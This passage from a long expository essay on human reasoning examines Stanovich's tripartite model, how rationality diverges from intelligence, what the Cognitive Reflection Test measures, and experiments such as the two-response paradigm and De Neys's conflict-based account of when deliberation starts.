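People in the last zone answer quickly and correctly using Type 1 processing. In *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) concede that older dual-process work exaggerated how important override is and how often it happens.

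The continuum is more realistic than a list of five separate errors, but it also weakens the list. An override failure gradually turns into a mindware gap as a person's grasp of a rule gets weaker, and Stanovich sees no sharp line between them. He even allows that noticing a conflict and having learned the rule well may be a single process. If so, some of what looks like a disposition to check one's answers is knowledge of the subject, and the reflective mind explains less.

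### Why intelligence tests miss part of rationality

On Stanovich's account, a rational response to a problem of this kind usually requires the capacity to sustain override, the tendency to initiate it, and the right mindware. Intelligence tests measure only the first. *On the distinction between rationality and intelligence*, a 2012 handbook chapter, explains that intelligence and rationality can diverge because they occupy different places in the tripartite model.

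The reason is how examiners give the tests. Psychologists distinguish *optimal performance*, which is how well people do when they know they should try their hardest, from *typical performance*, which is how well they do when they choose how hard to think. Anyone who sits an intelligence test knows that the first answer to come to mind probably won't be good enough. The bat-and-ball problem comes with no such warning, and the first answer that comes to mind looks fine.

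Critical thinking tests and intelligence tests also use different items. Woods gives the example of arguing that roses are living things because all living things need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, because something could need water without being alive. A critical thinking test might include this argument because belief and logic conflict in it. An intelligence test would replace the roses with letters so that beliefs couldn't interfere.

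Intelligence tests also remove ambiguity, whereas the Linda problem is somewhat ambiguous. A person who sees the two options side by side may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", and under that reading the popular answer could be correct. In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich treats interpreting the problem as part of a rational-thinking task. That seems fair for problems in ordinary life, which rarely come with clear instructions. But some people who "fail" the Linda problem may have sensibly answered a different question.

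Knowledge also matters. The British Psychological Society article by Stanovich and West gives the example of a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. But in a group of 1,000, there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones (5% of 999), so the probability is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Someone who doesn't know that the rarity of the virus matters could think about the problem for a long time and still not find the answer, and standard intelligence tests don't measure this knowledge.

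Stanovich makes a similar argument about tests of *executive function*, the mental control that keeps thought and behaviour directed at a goal. In the Stroop task, for example, a participant might see the word "red" in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so participants have to suppress that response. But the examiner has already told them what to do, so they differ only in how well they keep up the suppression. Stanovich concludes that the tests have a misleading name, because they don't require participants to decide what to suppress or when.

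Woods objects that how long people persist at a boring task depends less on the examiner's instructions than on their own continuing decision not to drift off or give up. Sustaining override might therefore involve initiating it repeatedly. If so, even a tightly structured test measures some of what Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind. This is a good objection to the claim that the executive does nothing, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that these tests give people much more help with starting than everyday life does.

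A typical item from a test of fluid intelligence, such as a pattern with a missing piece, has no tempting wrong answer to override. So Stanovich also has to assume that people keep such a puzzle in mind with the same capacity that they use to resist a tempting answer. That is plausible, because both depend on working memory, but these items don't test the assumption directly.

The best evidence for separating the two abilities comes from a 2010 experiment on belief bias by Evans and colleagues. Evans and Stanovich report that participants of higher ability suppressed their beliefs better than others only when the experimenters specifically instructed them to reason logically. One would expect this if intelligence helps people carry out an override but doesn't make them start one.

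### How strongly intelligence predicts rational thinking

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a long test that covers 20 components of rationality and four thinking dispositions. In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich summarised how various skills correlate with cognitive ability, drawing mostly on that test.

| Skill or bias | What it involves | Correlation with cognitive ability |
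|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic and scientific reasoning | Using base rates, testing hypotheses properly | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Avoiding belief bias | Judging an argument by its logic | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Avoiding framing effects | Choosing the same way when only the wording changes | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Avoiding anchoring | Not letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Temporal discounting | Weighing small rewards now against larger ones later | Fairly low |
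| Myside bias | Favouring evidence and arguments for one's own opinion | About zero |

A correlation of 0.5 means that differences in ability account for about a quarter of the variation in a skill. At 0.3, they account for 9%. Intelligent people therefore reason better about probability, on average, but somebody's test score is of little use in predicting whether the wording of a choice will sway them.

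In 2014 Stanovich and West put the correlations of intelligence with probabilistic and scientific reasoning at only 0.20 to 0.35. More recent figures are higher. Much of their earlier work used university students and short tasks, which would have lowered the correlations, as they probably did for Frederick's three-item test. Whatever the explanation, the gap between intelligence and this part of rationality now looks smaller than it did when Stanovich first drew attention to it.

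Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many classic biases, including framing effects and the conjunction fallacy, did not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, ability helped people avoid some other biases, such as belief bias and picking the matching cards in the Wason selection task.

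Many of the null results come from *between-subjects* designs, in which each participant sees only one version of a problem. One group might estimate the chance that Linda is a bank teller while another estimates the chance that she is a feminist bank teller. According to the tripartite model, ability makes no difference here because nothing prompts anyone to compare the two statements, so nobody initiates override and even a large capacity to sustain it goes unused. A sceptic could reply that no individual in such an experiment has contradicted themselves, so it is a strange place to look for differences in individual rationality.

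The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, who conducted the Beautiful Minds interview, raised a more serious difficulty. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what a set of tests has in common, and found that the general factor behind the rationality tasks correlated very strongly with general intelligence. That would leave little difference between intelligence and rationality as these tasks measure it.

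Stanovich answered that there is no general factor of rationality. On this view, rationality is like life stress, which researchers define by adding up events such as divorce, illness and losing a job. These events all contribute to stress, but there is no reason to expect a person who gets divorced to fall ill as well, or to look for a single hidden cause behind them. Stanovich now counts publishing a composite rationality score among their greatest regrets, because it suggested that rationality was a single quantity like general intelligence.

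The reply is reasonable, but if rationality is more than one thing, there are many gaps between it and intelligence, not just one. They range from modest for probabilistic reasoning to complete for myside bias.

Myside bias, the most striking entry in the table, is the clearest case of irrationality that intelligence doesn't prevent. In one task, people listed arguments about an issue and came up with more for their own side than against it. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found that the size of this imbalance had no correlation with cognitive ability. The tripartite model doesn't explain the differences in myside bias either, even though seeking out other points of view is one of the thinking dispositions Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind. A stable disposition ought to carry over from topic to topic, but in the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich says that people who show a lot of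 myside bias on one topic don't necessarily show it on another, and that it depends more on the belief than on the person who holds it. He accepts that these differences need another kind of theory.

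## Whether a separate reflective level is needed

Stanovich's case for a reflective mind rests on differences between people. The argument is short:

1. People of equal cognitive ability differ in how rationally they think.
2. Thinking dispositions, such as open-mindedness, predict some of these differences.
3. So the mind has a level, distinct from computational capacity, to which the dispositions belong.

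Someone could accept both premises and still doubt that there is a separate reflective level, because the premises are about statistics and the conclusion is about architecture.

### How much intelligence leaves unexplained

The first premise could be true simply because short tests are unreliable, since two unreliable tests of the same ability will correlate imperfectly. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, addressed this problem with *latent variables*, statistical estimates of what several tests have in common, which are in theory free of the random error in each test. Their 331 participants took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control (the ability to stay on a goal despite interference). They also took four tests of rationality: the Wason selection task, problems like the one about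 Linda, and two kinds of problem about base rates, the background frequencies that people tend to neglect.

Rationality and general intelligence had a latent correlation of 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variance. A model that fixed the correlation at 1 fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests also still shared variance after the researchers removed what general intelligence explained. These results support the premise, though for a rather narrow kind of rationality. The researchers dropped one of the base-rate tests because people who did well on the other tests did worse on it, and the remaining tests mostly measured skill with probabilities.

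Other results look worse for Stanovich. Kaufman found a much stronger correlation between general factors. Ritchie's review of *The Rationality Quotient*, the book that presents the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, highlights a correlation of 0.695 between the full score and a short test of analogies, antonyms and vocabulary. The short test therefore accounts for nearly half the variance in the full score, even though the assessment is supposed to measure what intelligence tests miss. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports research suggesting that irrationality may just be another measure of lower intelligence.

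Stanovich replies to Kaufman that rationality has no general factor. This argument relies on a distinction from measurement theory. In a *reflective* construct (the word has nothing to do with the reflective mind), the thing being measured causes the scores. A room's temperature causes the readings on all the thermometers in it, so they rise together and any one can replace another. In a *formative* construct, such as life stress in Stanovich's comparison, the scores together make up the thing being measured. Factor analysis assumes a common cause, so it suits only reflective constructs.

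Adding up unlike skills can also produce a high correlation with intelligence when each skill has only a modest one. Suppose an index has *k* equally weighted parts, each of which has a correlation of *r* with intelligence and *c* with every other part. The correlation of the whole index with intelligence is then

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

With 20 parts, *r* = 0.35 and *c* = 0.24 (the average correlation among the four rationality tests that Burgoyne and colleagues used), this comes to 0.66, close to the 0.695 that Ritchie found so damaging. Yet intelligence would explain only 12% of the variance in each part. The total correlates more strongly with intelligence because what is specific to each part tends to cancel out, while what the parts share with intelligence adds up. So the 0.695 counts against the composite score, which Stanovich has disowned, and much less against the claim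 that particular rational skills vary among equally intelligent people.

However, the reply weakens the argument for a separate reflective level. An index doesn't cause anything, so if rationality is only a sum of skills, its imperfect correlation with intelligence can't show that it belongs to a separate level. The argument for the reflective mind then has to rest on the dispositions.

### What dispositions add

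Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier work on thinking dispositions, which they didn't measure themselves. In a 2008 study by West and others, a composite measure of these dispositions accounted for 3% of the variance in rationality after the researchers controlled for SAT scores. In a 1997 study by Stanovich and West, open-minded students were better at judging the quality of arguments than their ability alone would predict.

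Three per cent is a small figure, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. The true figure is probably larger, because questionnaires are crude and reasoning problems are noisy, but this is still weak support for treating the reflective level as a separate third part of the mind. Woods quotes Stanovich's description of the evidence as "substantial and growing", and also a footnote in the same book where Stanovich concedes that the data on dispositions largely parallel those on intelligence.

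Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, give dispositions a bigger role. They found a weak common factor behind a set of bias tasks, which accounted for 12% and 22% of the variation in the tasks in their two samples of 253 and 210 people. Numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities) and actively open-minded thinking together explained 61% and 75% of that factor, or about 7% and 17% of the total variation in the tasks. Part of this is due to numeracy, so the share due to dispositions is smaller.

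*Actively open-minded thinking* has the best record of any disposition. It covers willingness to consider other opinions and postpone conclusions, and sensitivity to evidence against one's beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, describe the scales as strong predictors of performance on bias tasks, but point out that researchers usually measure the disposition with questionnaires rather than by observing what people do.

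People who agree that one should look for contrary evidence may not look for any, though their agreement might still predict good reasoning. Some psychologists treat actively open-minded thinking as a set of beliefs about how one ought to think, which people can learn just as they learn the conjunction rule. If scales of actively open-minded thinking measure only these beliefs, the finding is that people with better ideas about thinking tend to think better, and stored knowledge would explain that without a separate reflective level.

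People's answers to questionnaires sometimes don't match their behaviour. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports no correlation between cognitive reflection and people's ratings of their own diligence, perfectionism or prudence, traits one would expect in people who stop to check their answers. A behavioural test of the disposition would be better evidence, and many researchers have treated the Cognitive Reflection Test as one.

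### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

All three of Frederick's items are maths problems, so people might do well on them either because they resist lures or because they are good at maths.

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, compared the two explanations. They gave 252 online workers six items like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, six ordinary maths items chosen because they had a quick and popular wrong answer, and twelve maths items without one. The workers also did reasoning and choice problems that earlier researchers had used to show the test's predictive power.

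If resisting a lure is a special ability, items with lures should correlate more strongly with each other than with the other items. Attali and Bar-Hillel found little sign of this. When they fitted a model with one ability for the cognitive reflection items and another for the rest, the estimated correlation between the two abilities was 0.90. When they divided the items by whether they had a lure, it was at least 0.94. Most of the two-ability models fit significantly better than a one-ability model, but Attali and Bar-Hillel dismissed the difference because it was so small. A second study, of 1,286 people preparing for a graduate admissions test, gave a correlation of 0.92.

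The lures worked, in that people gave the tempting answers faster than the correct ones on all but two items. But having a lure didn't make an item better at predicting performance on the reasoning problems. Five cognitive reflection items had a correlation of 0.52 with the reasoning score, and so did the five best maths items without lures.

Another way to isolate reflection is to look at which mistake a person makes. Someone who says that the ball costs 10 cents has given in to the lure, while someone who says 15 cents has avoided it but got the maths wrong. Attali and Bar-Hillel describe a 2015 study in which Sinayev and Peters used this difference to separate the ability to resist the lure from the ability to calculate. Once the model included the ability to calculate, adding the ability to resist the lure did not improve its predictions of people's decisions.

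The largest body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, combined the results of many studies, with up to 20,307 participants for a single correlation. They found no evidence of a separate reflection factor, even for verbal versions of the test, and concluded that intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69% of the variance in scores. That percentage may be a little high. *Cognitive reflection test*, a paper on the order of the test's items, reports their estimates of the two abilities' correlations with test scores as 0.53 and 0.54. Two overlapping predictors of that strength can explain at most 57% of the variance, so the 69% figure presumably depends on further statistical corrections.

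In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) found that the Cognitive Reflection Test predicts a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgments better than more typical maths tests do. They attribute the whole of this advantage to reflection, and show that items without any maths can measure reflection too. By 2022 the test had looked like a good short maths test, a view previously held by Attali and Bar-Hillel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Frederick, Kahneman and others.

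Critics rarely join the researchers they criticised, and their doing so makes the later result more credible. The two papers may also conflict less than their titles suggest. In 2020 Attali and Bar-Hillel had used scores to predict performance only on reasoning and choice problems, which draw on much the same abilities as maths, and they allowed that outcomes such as religious scepticism might turn out differently. So cognitive reflection probably is a trait, but a high score on the original three items is poor evidence of it in any one person. A correlation between that score and performance on other reasoning problems may be mostly a correlation between two kinds of mathematical skill.

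### What starts an override

Suppose people do differ in how readily they stop and think. Stanovich attributes this difference to the reflective mind, which initiates override, but Woods asks what initiates the reflective mind.

If starting an override is itself Type 2 processing, and a person has to begin it deliberately, then something must have started it, and something else before that, without end. If it begins automatically, the regress stops. But then a reflective person's reflection starts in the same way that "10 cents" comes to mind, and it seems odd to call that reflective, or even rational.

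The solution is to accept that reflection starts automatically and that this is not odd. Woods partly explains why by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomous": a process may start by itself, or it may run by itself to the end. An accountant who has learned to distrust round totals might start re-adding a column without deciding to, but the adding is still slow and takes effort. The accountant is reflective because suspicion arises in the right places and leads to a real check. A disposition also needs no trigger, because it is a lasting trait of a person rather than something the person does.

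This answer stops the regress, but it changes the model. In the tripartite model, the reflective mind is part of Type 2 processing and therefore needs working memory. A trained suspicion that arises by itself doesn't obviously need any. The revised model has one kind of deliberate processing, plus whatever determines when it runs.

Pennycook (2016), in *What Makes us Think*, makes a similar complaint about dual-process theories in general. Default-interventionist and parallel theories both treat monitoring intuitive answers as a Type 2 process, which in effect makes Type 2 processing the cause of itself. Two accounts avoid this by assigning the monitoring to a more basic process.

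Valerie Thompson's account is the simpler one. An intuitive answer arrives with a *feeling of rightness*, which is stronger the more easily the answer comes to mind. A strong feeling leads people to keep the answer, and a weak one leads them to think again. That would explain why people stop at 10 cents for the ball but work out the price of Frederick's bagel. The feeling arises without a decision, so there is no regress.

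In Pennycook's own three-stage account, conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation. For example, imagine a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, a randomly chosen participant, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

1. Type 1 processes produce one or more initial answers. The description suggests "doctor" almost at once, and the lopsided numbers suggest "nurse" slightly later.
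2. The mind monitors these answers for conflict. If it detects none, either because there is none or because the monitoring fails, the person accepts the fastest answer with only cursory thought.
3. If it detects a conflict, more substantial Type 2 processing begins. This can be *rationalisation*, in which the person looks for reasons to keep "doctor", or decoupling, in which the person suppresses "doctor" in favour of "nurse" or some new answer.

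Pennycook tested the model in four experiments with a faster version of the task, in which a single trait such as "kind" replaced the description and the groups might be nannies and politicians. The results supported treating conflict detection and decoupling as separate sources of deliberation, and suggested that detection sometimes fails. (It isn't always clear which answer is right, though. If Paul's description fits doctors 199 times as often as it fits nurses, the two answers are equally probable. Burgoyne and colleagues noticed the same problem with one of their own items, about a man who wears Armani suits and works on Wall Street.)

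The model explains how deliberation can start without a reflective mind to start it, but Pennycook still includes dispositions as a separate top-down influence. People who value or enjoy analytic thinking may be more likely to engage in it whatever the problem contains. That seems right, because some people add up the bill even when nothing about it looks wrong. Thompson's account also doesn't explain why one person might check an answer when another who feels equally sure of it might not.

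### What would count as a level

A model with one extra number can fill that gap. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) gave 250 people seven bias tasks, including the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also measured each person's *monitoring confidence* (how sure they tend to be of an answer) and *control threshold* (how sure they need to be before acting on it). People with better reasoning ability, lower confidence and higher thresholds tended to do better on the tasks.

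Suppose two equally intelligent people are both 80% sure that the ball costs 10 cents. One needs to be 70% sure before answering and the other 90%. The first writes down 10 cents, while the second keeps thinking and may find the right answer. Both of Stanovich's premises are true of this pair. They have equal ability but differ in rationality, and a stable disposition predicts which of them will do better. Yet they have the same mental architecture, just as a thermostat set to 21 degrees has the same parts as one set to 18. So it doesn't follow from the premises that a separate reflective level is needed.

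Amitani (2014), reviewing Stanovich's book, asks what makes one kind of process distinct from another, and whether anything guarantees that the theory will stop at three parts. If a level is anything that predicts reasoning separately from intelligence, there will be more than three. Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between monitoring confidence and control thresholds, so each would need its own level. Numeracy would probably need one too. Woods suggests that even the algorithmic mind contains two different things, the procedures for working out an answer and the control of attention needed to resist the lure, and that the second might belong to a further mind.

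Amitani reports Stanovich's reply to the charge of multiplying minds, which is that it matters whether there is more than one kind of process, not whether there are two or three. This defends dual-process theory but gives no reason to prefer the tripartite version. Stanovich's own description of the levels as a hierarchy of control offers a better criterion. One thing is at a higher level than another if it determines whether the other runs. Numeracy is then not a separate level, because being good with numbers doesn't start or stop anything, and a fourth level would have to regulate the reflective mind. But a control threshold also determines whether deliberation runs, so by this criterion a single setting could be a level. "The reflective mind" would then be a convenient and harmless name for something much simpler than a mind, namely whatever governs when people deliberate.

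The hierarchy predicts more than that dispositions add a few per cent. It also predicts that ability should matter most among people who are inclined to use it, or whom an experimenter has told to use it. If *s* is the chance that someone starts to override a lure and *f* is the chance that they succeed once they have started, the chance of a correct answer by this route is *s* × *f*. Suppose greater capacity raises *f* from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a correct answer then rises from 0.10 to 0.18 for someone who seldom starts (*s* = 0.2), and from 0.40 to 0.72 for someone who usually does (*s* = 0.8).

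The evidence for a separate reflective level is mixed. In *Heuristics and biases*, Klaczynski (2014) studied 216 undergraduates and found that numeracy directly improved answers to probability problems only among students with relatively strong thinking dispositions and general ability. This result fits the tripartite model, as does the result on belief bias, in which ability helped only after people were told to reason logically.

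Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness*, tested the prediction on the Cognitive Reflection Test and got a different result. Warning people about the lures didn't increase the advantage of those with a large working memory in either of their two studies, although it should have done so by making everyone more likely to start an override. The advantage should also have been greater among slow answers than fast ones. The first study gave some support for this, but the second, designed to confirm it, gave none. People with more working memory did better throughout, perhaps because they were better at the maths or because the right answer came to them sooner.

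Even a clear result in Stanovich's favour would show only that starting to think hard and succeeding at it are different steps. Pennycook's model and a threshold both separate these steps without a reflective level. Evidence that dispositions predict reasoning shows that people differ in when they think hard and that intelligence tests miss some of this, but it can't show whether the difference comes from a separate system, a setting, a habit or a belief about good thinking.

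People's ability to evaluate their own goals is a stronger candidate for a separate level. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich describes how a person can represent a goal they don't currently have and use hypothetical reasoning to criticise the goals they do have. A smoker who wants a cigarette can wish not to want it. A threshold can't evaluate goals, though a person who reflects on past mistakes might decide to raise theirs. But Stanovich says people evaluate their goals by cognitive decoupling, a capacity of the algorithmic mind, so the difference may lie in what they are thinking about and not in the mechanism they use. Questionnaires on open-mindedness don't settle this, since people can score well without ever having questioned what they want.

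## How experiments separate intuition from deliberation in people

Default-interventionist theorists think that an intuitive answer to a problem like the bat and ball comes first, and that deliberation sometimes replaces it. Psychologists cannot observe this sequence directly, so they vary the problem, the time limit or the demands on memory, and infer the order from how people's answers change.

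### Belief against logic

In one of the oldest methods, participants must judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of whether they believe the conclusion. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard varied both whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable, which gave four types of argument.

| Argument | Follows? | Believable? | Acceptance rate |
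|---|---|---|---|
| No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| No nutritious things are cheap. Some vitamin tablets are cheap. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritious. | Yes | No | 56% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 71% |
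| No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. So some millionaires are not rich. | No | No | 10% |

On average, participants accepted 72.5% of the valid conclusions and 40.5% of the invalid ones, so validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points. Believability raised it by 47 points, from 33% to 80%. Believability had a larger effect when the argument was invalid, perhaps because people look for a flaw mainly when they dislike the conclusion.

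These percentages don't show whether logic or belief affects people's answers first. To find out whether the two depend on different kinds of processing, researchers have to interfere with one influence and see whether the other remains.

### Time pressure and memory load

If logical answers depend on working memory and belief-based answers don't, then hurrying people should make them rely less on logic and more on belief. Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes tested this in 2005 by giving one group a strict time limit and letting another take as long as it wanted. The hurried group was less logical and more biased towards believable conclusions.

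The direction of the change matters, because people in a hurry might simply guess. Suppose that time pressure makes them guess on a share *g* of the problems, and that they accept half the conclusions they guess about. An acceptance rate of *a* per cent then becomes

(1 − *g*)*a* + 50*g*.

If people guess half the time, the four rates in the table move towards 50, from 89, 56, 71 and 10 to 69.5, 53, 60.5 and 30. The effect of logic falls from 32 points to 16, and the effect of belief from 47 to 23.5. Guessing at any rate *g* shrinks both effects in the same proportion, so it can't explain why belief becomes more influential. When one effect grows and the other shrinks, the time limit must have interfered with something required for logical answers but not for belief-based ones.

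In a similar test in 2006, Wim De Neys had people memorise a pattern of dots, judge an argument, and then reproduce the pattern. The memory load reduced correct answers when belief and logic conflicted but not when they agreed. This is close to what the working-memory definition of Type 2 processing predicts. The result isn't decisive, since people who can no longer follow the logic will still get an argument right if belief favours the same answer.

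The bigger problem is that the effects are often small. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which such constraints reduced accuracy on a wide range of bias tasks from 62% to 52%. If correct answers required deliberation and the constraints prevented it, accuracy should have fallen much further. Either people still managed to deliberate, or many correct answers didn't require it.

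Response times also don't show whether people think of the wrong answer before the right one. People who resist a lure usually take longer than people who give in to it. They may have thought of the wrong answer and then corrected it, but Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that they may instead have started deliberating straight away and never considered the wrong answer.

### Signs of conflict in wrong answers

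People who give a wrong answer may still have some sense that it is wrong. *Conflict detection* studies test for this by comparing problems that contain a lure with nearly identical ones that don't.

For example, suppose you can draw one marble from either of two trays, and you win a prize if it is red. The small tray has 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives better odds (10% against 9%), but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In the control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and better odds. Someone who only counts red marbles should find both versions equally easy. If people who wrongly choose the large tray are slower or less confident than they are in the control version, the proportions must have had some effect on them.

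In *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, Burič (2023) made this kind of comparison with 196 participants, who rated their confidence on an eleven-point scale. Their confidence was about 1.0 point lower when they fell for the lure in a logical argument than when they correctly solved a control version. On base-rate problems, such as the one about the nurses and doctors, it was about 0.4 points lower. They also took about three-quarters of a second longer on the base-rate problems. They took no longer on the logical arguments, so the two supposed signs of conflict, lower confidence and slower responses, did not occur together there.

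Conflict detection also occurs outside logic and probability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although Noah, not Moses, took them. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (2025), Beucler and De Neys tested this question in three experiments. They report that people were less confident when they answered "two" than when they correctly answered ordinary questions, even under a deadline and a memory load.

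This evidence counts against the view that everyone who falls for a lure is oblivious to it, but not against the view that many people are. An average drop in confidence could come from a large drop in some people and none in others, and some studies have found no sign of conflict detection at all. Even people who feel uneasy about a problem may have no idea of the right answer or of what is causing the unease.

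### Asking for two answers

The *two-response paradigm*, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests the order of events more directly. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. If people solve these problems by first falling for the lure and then correcting themselves, most who finish with the right answer should have started with the wrong one.

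In early versions, participants could have deliberated before giving their first answer. Bago and De Neys made this harder in four experiments with a total of 419 people. In one experiment, they only asked for a quick first answer. In another they set a three-second deadline, in a third they gave people a dot pattern to remember, and in the last they combined the deadline with the memory task. They chose three seconds because people in a preliminary study took almost that long just to read the final part of a problem and click on an option.

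Each person judged eight logical arguments and eight base-rate problems, half of them with a lure. On the problems with lures, the answers followed these patterns:

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common pattern was a wrong answer that people never corrected, as default-interventionist theories predict. Surprisingly, most trials that ended with a right answer had also started with one (74.8% for base-rate problems and 87.6% for logical arguments). People sometimes corrected a wrong first answer, and they took longer when they did.

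Neither the deadline nor the load reduced how often people got both their first and final answers right. This was somewhat more common in the two experiments with a load, but the load probably didn't help. In one of those experiments, people gave their final answers without the load, and those answers were also more accurate, so the participants may just have been better at the problems.

Guessing is a more serious worry, because every problem had only two options. The problems without lures give a rough idea of how often people guessed. Participants' first answers to these were wrong on about 8% of the base-rate trials and 23% of the logical ones. If all those errors were guesses, about as many guesses should have been right by chance. If people guessed equally often on problems with lures, chance would account for about a quarter of the correct first answers to the base-rate problems with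 lures and about half of those to the logical ones. Bago and De Neys reply that participants were confident in these answers and tended to show the same pattern from problem to problem, which random guessers wouldn't. That is a good reason to think chance accounts for less than these estimates, but the base-rate result is still more secure than the logical one.

The deadline was also less strict than it sounds, because the clock started only when the conclusion of an argument appeared. By then the first premise had been on the screen for four seconds and the second for two, so a quick thinker could have started to put them together. This matters less for the base-rate problems, in which people saw the numbers only after the clock had started.

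No deadline can completely rule out deliberation, because dual-process theories include no time limit for an intuitive answer, only the claim that Type 1 processing is relatively fast. A defender of the older view can always argue that three seconds was enough time to deliberate. De Neys accepts this, but points out that the classic evidence for the older view came from experiments with the same kinds of constraint, usually in a milder form.

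### Whether abler people have better intuitions

If many right answers come to mind immediately, more intelligent people may do better on these problems partly because their first thoughts are better. In the tripartite model, the emphasis is instead on their greater ability to override a bad first thought.

*Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) tested the two explanations with a method that resembles the Stroop task. Participants judged each conclusion by logic or by belief, depending on a cue. If belief is the more automatic response, it should interfere with judgments of logic more than logic interferes with judgments of belief, just as reading interferes with naming colours.

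In the first experiment, which tested 112 students, whether they did better using logic or belief depended on their ability. When the two conflicted, the least able quarter did better when told to use belief, as the traditional theory predicts, while more able students did better when told to use logic. An argument's validity seemed to interfere with the more able students' judgments even when they were supposed to ignore it. A second experiment, in which 224 students judged base-rate problems by "statistics" or by "belief", had the same result. Half of these students had to answer within five seconds, which lowered their performance a little but didn't change the pattern.

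This is good evidence that ability affects more than override, but it has limits. The students in the second experiment saw the information for 15 seconds before the cue appeared, which is plenty of time to think about it. "Ability" was also a composite of intelligence, numeracy, cognitive reflection and open-mindedness, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the algorithmic mind from those of the reflective mind. Finally, the problems were fairly easy, and Thompson and colleagues expect that even very able people would have to deliberate on harder ones, such as comparing two ratios.

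Some research also casts some doubt on whether these "logical intuitions" are about logic. The argument "if it is raining, then the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it is raining" is invalid, since a burst pipe could have wet the street. But it looks more like a valid argument than one with the same premises and the conclusion that it isn't raining. In *Logical Intuition Is Not Really About Logic* (2022), Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that this superficial resemblance interfered with judgments of belief as much as real validity did.

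People might therefore be responding to features that usually accompany validity, such as whether the premises and the conclusion match. Something similar may happen in the base-rate problems. With 995 nurses and 5 doctors, someone can correctly pick "nurse" just because 995 is a big number, without understanding probability. These shortcuts are still intuitions that produce right answers, so this objection doesn't support the idea that right answers require deliberation. But it does suggest that the intuitions would fail when the superficial features and the logic lead to different answers.

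### Exclusivity and the switch

De Neys uses this evidence to criticise *exclusivity*, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. The assumption applies only to problems with a lure, in which intuition supposedly produces the lure and deliberation the correct answer.

A related criticism concerns the *switch*, or whatever makes a person stop relying on intuition and start deliberating. Pennycook had complained that in many theories deliberation has to start itself, and De Neys traces this to exclusivity. If only deliberation can produce the right answer to the marble problem, a person who intuitively favours the large tray has nothing to compare that choice with.

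Theorists have tried to escape this circle by proposing an undemanding kind of deliberation that monitors intuition. De Neys replies that if this light deliberation is enough to find the right answer, the demanding kind is unnecessary, and if it isn't enough, it can't detect that the intuitive answer conflicts with the right one. Adding a third system to compare the answers doesn't help either, since deliberation would first have to supply one of them. A theorist could say without contradiction that people never start deliberating on their own once they have an intuitive answer, but that wouldn't explain how some people correct themselves.

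De Neys's alternative resembles Pennycook's model, in which intuition can supply both answers, but it also gives each answer a strength. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|.

Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold. Intuitions of similar strength therefore make people think, whereas a clear winner leads to an immediate answer. Here is how this might work for three people facing the two trays, with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.75:

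| Strength of "large tray" | Strength of "small tray" | *U* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Wrong answer at once, perhaps with some doubt |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Right answer at once |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Deliberation |

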